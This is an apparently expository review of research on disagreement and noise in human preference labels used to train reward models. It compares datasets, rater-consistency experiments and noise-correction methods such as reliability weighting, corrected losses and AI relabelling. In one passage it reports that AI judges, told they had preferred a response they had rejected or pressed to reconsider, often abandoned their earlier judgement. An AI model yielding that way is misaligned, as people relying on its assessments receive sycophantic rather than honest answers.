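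Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, so developers are wrong to treat them as noise. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the raters. Many pairs that raters agreed on must also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused a disagreement. When three of the researchers independently sorted new pairs by cause, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

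The number of contested pairs doesn't show why raters disagree either, because ordinary error alone can produce frequent disagreement. If four raters each had an 83% chance of finding the better answer, as in the error model, they would split on about 52% of pairs. That figure isn't directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%, because MultiPref allowed ties and the researchers left out the mildest disagreements.

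The list is still a good guide to what instructions can and can't fix. One MultiPref user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" One answer was that the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. In its InstructGPT guidelines, OpenAI told raters to reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. Under that rule, raters should prefer the second answer, provided it gives the correct result, 20. Few users would object to the rule, so the developer loses little by imposing it.

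Another user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both answers were verses full of invented words and kitchen noises. A guideline writer could tell raters to prefer the verse with more invented words, or the one with the steadier rhythm, and agreement would probably rise. But the labels would reflect that writer's taste in nonsense verse, and the developer would not learn from them that readers were divided.

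Length falls between these cases. A rule that the shorter of two equally good answers wins would settle many comparisons like the one about necklaces. It would also impose a preference for brevity, though a developer may have good reason to want that. The rule would be consistent with Coyne's suggestion that style can follow the designers' wishes, as long as nobody presents the labels as evidence of what users prefer.

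### How reward models treat contested pairs

An ideal reward model would give two answers similar scores if people are divided over them. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. One kind predicted the helpfulness scores, from one to five, that raters had given in HelpSteer2. When trained on combined labels, it scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart where most saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on those where raters had strong and opposite preferences.

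The researchers describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed ones, but for this model, 1.22 is about halfway between the gaps for ties and clear winners. The increase for the most divisive pairs is more worrying, since those should have the smallest gap. Standard reward models also couldn't be used to find divisive pairs. Treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement gave an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

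Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not solve this. A single score can't show whether everyone finds an answer mediocre or half the raters love it and half dislike it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts an average and a spread, and a wide spread marks an answer as divisive. These models detected strong disagreement with an AUC of up to 0.65, and the best of them predicted individual choices about as well as before. Detection improved but is still too weak to rely on for any particular pair.

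AI judges had the same problem. One widely used judging prompt picked a winner about as often on contested MultiPref pairs of answers (73.8%) as on pairs where raters agreed (73.1%). When one answer in a contested pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who trains an assistant to be cautious could therefore lose points for a policy that many people support.

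### Separate ratings and direct choices

Developers collect comparisons partly because they expect people to find choosing easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people label the same data both ways. They used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harm, and recruited 33 computer science students. In one task, the students rated each response on its own, from one to five. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one or neither, and marked how much better it was. The students did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order, and two students labelled each item.

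Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the separate ratings and 0.43 for the direct choices. These figures measure agreement on different things, so the researchers also converted the ratings into choices, counting the higher-rated response as the winner. Kappa was then 0.38 for the converted ratings and 0.40 for the direct choices. Neither calculation suggests that choosing produces more consistent labels than rating.

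HelpSteer2 suggests the opposite, though only tentatively, with raters agreeing more when they compared responses directly than when they scored them separately. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389 from the differences between its separate helpfulness scores, while NVIDIA reported 0.489 for its raters' direct preferences. However, the scales differed, and the response pairs may have too. The instructions may also affect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, whereas NVIDIA described each level of preference.

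The second finding is that the students disagreed on different items in the two tasks. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two labels were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two tasks' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical lists. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format and that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item.

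With only two labels per item, though, the overlap could be low even if the same items were ambiguous in both tasks. Suppose 56% of pairs are toss-ups, as in the toss-up model, and raters in each task happen to disagree widely on 13% of all pairs. Each task's wide disagreements would then fall on a random 23% of the toss-ups, so the two lists would overlap by only 0.23. Showing that the format made the difference would require more raters per item or a repeat of the same task.

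The experiment also gives a rough measure of how consistent people are with themselves. A student's two tasks gave the same outcome, including ties, 60% of the time. In 12% of cases, the student rated one response higher but chose the other. Most of the rest involved a tie in one task and a preference in the other. Weighted kappa was 0.50 between a student's own two labels and about 0.40 between students, which suggests that some of the differences between students were stable. But the gap is small, and much of the disagreement between two people seems to be of a kind that also occurs between one person's two labels.

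Dsouza and Kovatchev also collected labels from language models, counting whichever response was more predictable to a model as that model's choice. The models agreed strongly with each other (kappa of at least 0.75) but much less with the students. People almost never disagreed on the same pairs as the models did. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the AI judges of 2026.

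### Secretly swapped choices

Raters who have a firm preference would probably object if somebody reversed it. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a technique from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the swap only 13% of the time, and psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness.

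Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant saw 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's data and picked the better response in each pair. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a single response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. The new page didn't label the response "A" or "B" or show the other one.

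Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps, but nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Including these nine, 20 participants showed some awareness of the manipulation.

One pair of responses answered a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness.

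Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons by which response they fitted, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Wu takes the experiment as evidence that the way researchers ask for preferences shapes the preferences they record. But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the first choice was random. To notice it, a participant has to remember the wording of one response among 40 and see that the text on the page differs. People can choose for a good reason and soon forget the details. They may also suspect that something is wrong and say nothing, because they assume they clicked on the wrong response or don't want to complain.

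The written reasons support this objection. Among participants who gave specific reasons without objecting, more described the response they had originally chosen (69 cases) than the one on the page (42). Those who described their original choice apparently remembered what they had liked about it, even though they did not report the mismatch. A participant who had chosen at random would have had no such reason to remember.

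Wu replies that it doesn't matter in practice whether a rater misses a wrong label or notices it and doesn't object, because the error stays in the data either way. This is true of errors that occur after the choice, such as a software bug that records the wrong response, and asking raters to confirm their choices would catch few of these errors. In ordinary labelling, however, nobody swaps the responses, and the label records the choice the rater made while both were on the screen.

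The experiment casts more doubt on written explanations. In about a fifth of the swaps, people sincerely explained why they preferred something they had rejected. This is another reason for caution about the explanations HelpSteer2's raters wrote.

Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's researchers had matched the company's raters 63% of the time. If the existing labels are right 75% of the time, which was the error model's estimate, a 56.1% match means that Wu's participants were right about 62% of the time.

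That would be poor, but there are other explanations. Like Anthropic's researchers, Wu's participants judged answers to a stranger's requests. Both responses in each pair came from weak early models, and in many pairs neither may have been much good. Some participants may have had firm preferences that differed from the original raters'.

AI judges can also fail to keep to their choices. Wu told 15 AI models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. When the models could still see their earlier reasoning, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead told models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

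### The same comparison three days later

Test-retest consistency measures more directly whether people keep to their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of it. The main study examined whether people like assistants to use stored personal information. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to facts about them and one without. They could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same.

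Ten participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs, without seeing their earlier choices:

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people judged answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. Even so, they preferred the same answer only about two-thirds of the time. Two different raters agreed at least that often in several of the large projects, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

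The sample is very small. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. In the 68% figure, a change from a preference to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch. If a tenth of the repeats were changes of this kind, people who chose one answer over the other both times would have chosen the same one 76% of the time. Some changes may have been reasonable, since a person who has already solved the problem may want a different kind of answer.

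If people have a settled preference and depart from it at random, the error model applies to a single person. A retest rate of 68% then means that each choice matches the settled preference 80% of the time. The match rate is about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. Both kinds of label are therefore informative, but labels for slight preferences are much less so.

The researchers kept only the 291 "much better" labels for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. A perfect model would predict about 85%, based on the estimate above. Dropping slight preferences makes the test less noisy but can hurt training, as OpenAI found with its summaries.

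Close comparisons also matter in training, even though their labels are less reliable. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. The models learned almost nothing useful when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the closest scores, but they still learned most of what they should when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the clearest difference in score. Real raters don't get every close comparison wrong, so the experiment exaggerates the danger, but it gives developers a reason to collect more labels for close pairs instead of discarding them.

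### What raters read before choosing

A rater's choice can be unstable simply because they did not read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The interface blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each person was reading and for how long. Three people judged each pair, after a tutorial with two examples and two practice items.

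In 54% of comparisons, participants went back to the prompt or one of the responses after moving on from it. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of comparisons, to the one they rejected in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. When they reread anything, they usually finished on their chosen response. The researchers suggest that this was a final check. Participants may also have already decided and been looking for confirmation.

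Participants skipped the later parts of responses more than the earlier parts. In the example about bread in the fridge, the longer answer might start with a correct explanation and make its false claims about sourdough and vitamins only in the last paragraph. A rater who stopped halfway would see a full, helpful answer and miss the reason to reject it. Skipping is sometimes sensible, since one bad paragraph can be enough to rule a response out. Participants may also have skipped more than usual because the text was blurred and they had to move the mouse along each line to read it.

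Raters agreed more when they reread, and less when they read for a long time or moved between sections often. Hard comparisons probably cause both slow reading and disagreement. These correlations don't show that asking raters to hurry, or to read everything twice, would improve their labels. A developer could still use reading time to decide which pairs need another rater, but this evidence doesn't justify treating slow raters as careless. A very quick choice on a long answer is at least as suspect as a slow one.

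### Whether there is a preference to record

All these studies leave open a more radical possibility, that some labels don't record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this happens often. Their case can be set out in five steps:

1. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a classic study from 1964, many voters gave practically random answers when researchers asked them the same political question again.
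2. People also form preferences on the spot, using whatever seems important at the time. They respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two mean the same.
3. People understand the same criterion in different ways. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.
4. These problems are most common with unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden questions, and AI developers increasingly ask raters about such matters.
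5. The resulting errors can favour one side, so collecting more labels doesn't necessarily cancel them out.

Developers should check whether labels record real preferences before working out how to combine them. The first two steps of this argument rest on decades of research. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The argument depends on how often people labeling AI assistants' answers lack a stable preference.

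The most relevant data on helpfulness come from PRISM, in which people scored assistants' answers on a scale up to 100. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, and four a misunderstanding or lapse of attention. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

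These proportions don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The researchers' wider estimates are unreliable. The main text gives a rate of 20% for PRISM, while an appendix gives 55% at the same threshold for similar prompts. The 20% comes from 136 cases, but the two answers were identical in only 65 of them. In the other 71, a rater could score the two answers differently without contradicting themselves.

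In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers present as evidence for the fifth step.

The researchers compared how much a person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This doesn't measure whether people would repeat their ratings. A careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones could look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about privacy as very harmful would look consistent. The 13-point gap may partly reflect this difference in how people rate, and it doesn't show that the stricter raters had more genuine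 preferences.

A better test used three pairs of prompts, with the same meaning worded differently within each pair. In 16.7% of cases, a person's harm scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 5% for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. People without technical knowledge may not have realised that the requests were equivalent.

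These harm figures don't apply directly to helpfulness. People rating the harm of a prompt have to imagine what somebody might do with the answer, while people rating helpfulness have two finished answers to read. A person's scores from 0 to 100 can also drift without changing which answer they prefer. The closest parallel is probably a technical answer that the rater doesn't understand. Confident wording could then sway the choice, much as technical terms seem to have swayed the ratings of the reactor prompts.

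The third step of the argument applies most easily to helpfulness labels, since "helpful" is the paper's own example. A retest would not detect the problem it describes. The first step probably applies to answers that hardly differ, especially when raters can't call a tie. But the evidence does not support the argument as a general account of helpfulness labels. In the three-day retest, raters repeated their choices much more often than chance would predict, even though many choices changed.

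How serious the objection is also depends on what the labels are for. Raters who apply a developer's guidelines, as in Coyne's extension model, don't need a preference of their own, so an unstable label only means that they applied the guidelines inconsistently. A missing preference matters much more if the labels are meant to show what users want or to give the public a say, because no method of combining votes can recover opinions the raters never had.

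Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. This adds little to a project's cost and would show whether its labels are as unstable as the small studies suggest. It is less useful for judging individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but for someone who keeps to 70% of their choices, 20 repeats give a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, which is too wide to tell an ordinary rater from a very good or a very poor one.

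## Correcting noisy labels after they are collected

Repeating some comparisons shows a developer how unstable the labels are. To correct for the noise, the developer can buy more labels for the same comparisons, drop doubtful labels, give some raters more weight, change the training loss, or have AI models relabel the data.

Many of these methods start from the flip model, which is the error model stated in terms of mistakes. The recorded label reverses the true preference with probability e, the flip rate, which equals 1 − p.

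### More labels for each comparison

A majority vote removes many independent mistakes, but the benefit depends heavily on the flip rate:

| One label wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

Extra votes help little on a hard comparison with a flip rate of 40%. When the flip rate is 60%, most raters share a mistake, such as trusting a link they haven't clicked, and voting makes the label worse. Averaging over many comparisons doesn't remove a shared bias either.

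Even at a flip rate of 20%, extra votes on the same comparison are an expensive way to improve training data. One label provides about 0.28 bits of information about which answer is better, and the majority vote of three labels provides 0.52. Three labels on three different comparisons provide 0.83 bits in total, which supports OpenAI's decision in 2020 to collect mostly one label per comparison. Extra votes are easier to justify for test data, where they can raise the accuracy ceiling.

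### Flagging and dropping doubtful labels

Dropping labels costs almost nothing, but the developer has to work out which ones are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the share of noisy labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Original labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of how harmful an answer is | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of helpfulness | 3.58% |
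| UltraFeedback | Ratings by an AI model | 6.09% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Choices between two answers | 38.97% |
| SHP | Comparisons based on Reddit votes | 47.77% |

Despite the paper's title, these flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on that item, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in Anthropic's data. The paper defines a sample as a prompt with a single answer, so it apparently split each comparison into two samples, labelling the answer the rater chose as good and the one the rater rejected as bad.

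This split could produce many flags by itself. Suppose both answers about bread in the fridge are excellent and a rater slightly prefers A. After the split, B counts as a bad answer. A classifier that sees B alone will probably rate it as good, and Cleanlab may flag the label even though the rater made no mistake. The same can happen to the preferred answer when both are poor. This may be why the two datasets built from comparisons have far more flags than the three built from ratings.

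The estimate can also count legitimate disagreement as error. If most raters like long answers, the classifier learns to predict that preference, and careful raters who prefer short ones will regularly contradict it. The classifier also makes mistakes.

A flip rate of 39% is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's check, in which researchers agreed with raters on about 63% of comparisons. If both groups had been wrong 39% of the time, they would have agreed on only 52%. The two figures are consistent only if the researchers were almost always right. The 38.97% is better read as the share of labels that a classifier flags as wrong.

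The paper's remedy is a training method called SelectiveRM, which uses optimal transport to match labelled answers with the reward model's predictions. The method penalises a match if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. It matches only a fixed share of the data, with the lowest total penalty, so it tends to leave out labels that contradict those of similar answers. The researchers set the share using Cleanlab's estimate, which would exclude almost two-fifths of the samples in Anthropic's data.

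They tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with few flags, after flipping 20% of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This shows that the method can recover from artificial flips, but not that it can tell a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent with similar answers than wrong labels are. It would therefore miss a bias that most raters share.

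In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor tested how selecting training data for rater agreement affects a reward model. From OpenAI's summary comparisons, they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture that matched the original data, and one chosen at random. On 1,267 other comparisons, the reward model trained on the mixture was the most accurate. The one trained on low agreement, where near-even splits give little information about which summary is better, was clearly the least accurate.

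They also checked how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Quality rated by experts | Low agreement | High agreement | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Factual consistency | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
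| Relevance | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Filtering for agreement changed which qualities the model learned. The high-agreement model was best at factual consistency but worse than the mixed and random ones at coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor warn that high-agreement comparisons may teach superficial features, because people agree most easily when one summary is much better than the other. The random set, which had a similar range of agreement to the mixture, also did well, so developers may not need a special mixture and can leave the hard comparisons in. OpenAI's failed attempt at filtering in 2020 also suggests this.

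Agreement filters remove minority views as well as hard prompts, so the remaining data makes users look more alike than they are.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

A developer can keep the disputed comparisons and give more weight to the more accurate raters. Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are each right 60% of the time pick B, so B wins the majority vote. The first rater's vote favours A by odds of 9 to 1, and the other two together favour B by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. If the raters err independently, the probability that A is the better answer is 80%.

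The difficulty is finding out who is reliable without knowing the right answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate both together, using an approach that dates from 1979:

1. Estimate the true preference for each comparison from all the votes.
2. Estimate how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie when the true preference appears to be A, B or a tie.
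3. Estimate the true preferences again, giving more weight to raters who appear reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The method then drops comparisons whose estimated result is a tie. It gives the rest more weight in training if reliable raters agreed on them, though an evenly split comparison still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two small language models and three training methods. They compared it with ordinary training on the same data, using two automatic benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. The method did better on 32 of 36 measurements, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. For Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref with Direct Preference Optimization, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark,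 after adjusting for answer length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on the other.

The largest gains need more caution. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with a method called SimPO reduced its win rate on the second benchmark from 36.9% to 6.1%. Reliability weighting raised this to 26.1%, a large improvement over the failed run but still worse than not training at all.

Part of the benefit may come from filtering. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons and 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons as ties, compared with 12% of each when all raters counted equally. Just dropping the comparisons on which raters felt least confident raised Llama's win rate on the second benchmark to 45.2%, achieving about half of the full gain.

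HelpSteer2 also has no rater identities. Huang and colleagues instead treated each of the six label positions in a record as a single rater, as if one person had given every first label, another every second label, and so on. They found systematic differences between the positions, but each position may combine labels from many people. A careful rater and a careless one could then share a reliability score, so the gains on HelpSteer2 are weak evidence that the method can identify good raters. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, but most of those with very low scores had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

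The method's main weakness is that it measures reliability by agreement among raters, and knowing their true identities would not fix this. Like NVIDIA's filter, it can penalise the only rater who looked up a claim and found it false. Including some items with known right answers, such as comprehension checks, would give the estimates a standard that doesn't depend on agreement.

### Changing the training loss

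Ordinary training tolerates a good deal of random label noise without any correction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 75.7% after researchers replaced half of them with arbitrary ones. About half of the arbitrary labels would favour the right answer by chance, so this is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels.

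A developer can try to recover some of the lost accuracy by building the flip rate into the loss. Let d be the reward model's score for the answer the rater chose, minus its score for the other. The ordinary loss is L(d) = −log sigmoid(d). Under the flip model, a label can arise because the rater recorded the true preference or because they reversed the opposite one. Its probability is

(1 − e) × sigmoid(d) + e × sigmoid(−d).

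The negative logarithm of this average is never more than the average of the two negative logarithms. Using that average instead gives the smoothed loss:

S(d) = (1 − e)L(d) + eL(−d).

With e = 0.2, smoothing treats every label as 80% of a vote for the chosen answer and 20% of a vote for the other. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased, because its average over possible flips differs from the loss that clean labels would give. An unbiased corrected loss C has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible true preference:

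(1 − e)C(d) + eC(−d) = L(d)

(1 − e)C(−d) + eC(d) = L(−d)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. C(−d) cancels out, and since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e,

C(d) = [(1 − e)L(d) − eL(−d)] / (1 − 2e).

For e = 0.2 and a score difference of 1, L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L(1) | 0.313 |
| Smoothed | 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 | 0.513 |
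| Corrected | (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 | −0.02 |

If the rater had reversed the label, the corrected loss would be 1.647. The average over flips is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the loss for a clean label.

The negative value shows that the corrected loss can encourage overfitting. The ordinary loss can't fall below zero, so moving two scores further apart reduces it less and less. The corrected loss has no lower limit. At e = 0.2, once the scores are far apart, each further point of difference reduces it by about 0.33. The correction works only on average, and a model that memorises individual labels can keep reducing the loss on all of them, including the flipped ones. Smoothing prevents this because the smoothed loss is lowest at a difference of 1.39 and rises beyond it.

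Correction also needs more data. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the upper bound on a trained model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same bound as with clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. In their experiments, which included Anthropic's data with extra noise, the corrected loss did better than ordinary training and smoothing.

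The developer still has to know the flip rate, e. Suppose 73% of careful raters would prefer A, which corresponds to a true score difference of 1, and 20% of labels are flipped. About 64% of the labels then favour A. With unlimited labels, the ordinary loss would give a difference of 0.57, the smoothed loss 0.34 and the corrected loss 1. But the same labels could come from careful raters who are divided 64 to 36, with no flips at all, and the corrected loss would then exaggerate the preference. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that e is known and, in practice, choose it by testing different values on held-out data.

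A single flip rate also fails when raters make more errors on hard prompts. Suppose they flip 5% of labels on easy comparisons and 35% on hard ones, and the developer uses the average of 20% for both. If the true score difference is 1 in each case, training with the corrected loss gives about 1.7 on the easy comparisons and 0.47 on the hard ones. When more than 80% of labels favour the same answer, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The model becomes overconfident on obvious choices and learns too little from the close comparisons that matter in reinforcement learning.

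Two newer methods estimate a separate flip rate for each item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) predicts the rate from features of the text, alternating between updating this estimate and updating the language model. On data with item-dependent noise, the method predicted preferences more accurately than plain Direct Preference Optimization. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, note that these rates generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. They add a small set of clean labels, from experts or repeated labelling, and train an estimator so that the corrected labels resemble the clean ones for similar answers. They then use the estimated rates in a version of the corrected loss.

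This means whoever supplies the clean labels sets the standard. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They acknowledge that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but they treat practical help as the true preference and labels favoring the empathetic answer as noise. This approach suits a developer applying its own standard, but not one trying to learn what users want.

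### People guiding AI labels

A small set of trusted labels can also guide AI models that relabel everything else. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Fewer than 20 people labelled the trusted set. They had an AI-written guideline for each pair and could use search engines and AI assistants, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

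The researchers then repeated three steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. Find unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, after showing them up to eight similar pairs with human labels.

To see how well different procedures reproduced the trusted labels, Liu and colleagues labelled that set again in four ways:

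| Procedure | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People working without AI tools were less able to check facts or run code, which probably explains why the combination did better on objective pairs. On subjective pairs, the two performed almost equally until the AI models were also given human-labelled examples.

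These figures measure agreement with Skywork's standard. People made the trusted labels with AI tools and detailed guidelines, so procedures that used the same kind of help had an advantage. The team also discarded pairs when a person couldn't tell which answer was better, which removed some of the hardest cases. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better on their own.

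Human labels helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. Reward models averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks before the researchers added newly curated data. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators the guidelines and other information about each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2.

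In a second, automatic stage, the researchers used their reward models to decide which of the remaining labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. They agreed with only 57% and 61% of the reversals made using two older reward models. This is another reason to doubt automatic noise estimates, since a model that contradicts a label may be wrong.

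The final dataset had 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on it averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Curation was essential to this result. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement.

### Comparing the costs

Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. In a sample budget, they assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples. At those prices, labelling 100,000 comparisons would cost:

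| Approach | Labelling cost |
|---|---|
| One human label each | $50,000 |
| Three human labels each | $150,000 |
| Four human labels each, as in MultiPref, to estimate reliability | $200,000 |
| Human labels for 10,000 and AI labels for the rest | $9,500 |

Human labels would cost far more if each comparison took 10 minutes, as in WebGPT. Filtering and changing the loss require no new labels unless the developer adds a clean set, but they still have a cost. For example, if a filter discards 39% of labels that cost $0.50 each, each remaining label has effectively cost $0.82.

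AI relabelling is by far the cheapest way to produce a large dataset, but the whole dataset then reflects the judgement of a few people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following a fixed guideline for each pair makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. In the example above, having a second, differently recruited group label the same 10,000 comparisons would add only $5,000. The developer could then see which labels depend on whom it hired before the AI models copy them 90,000 times.
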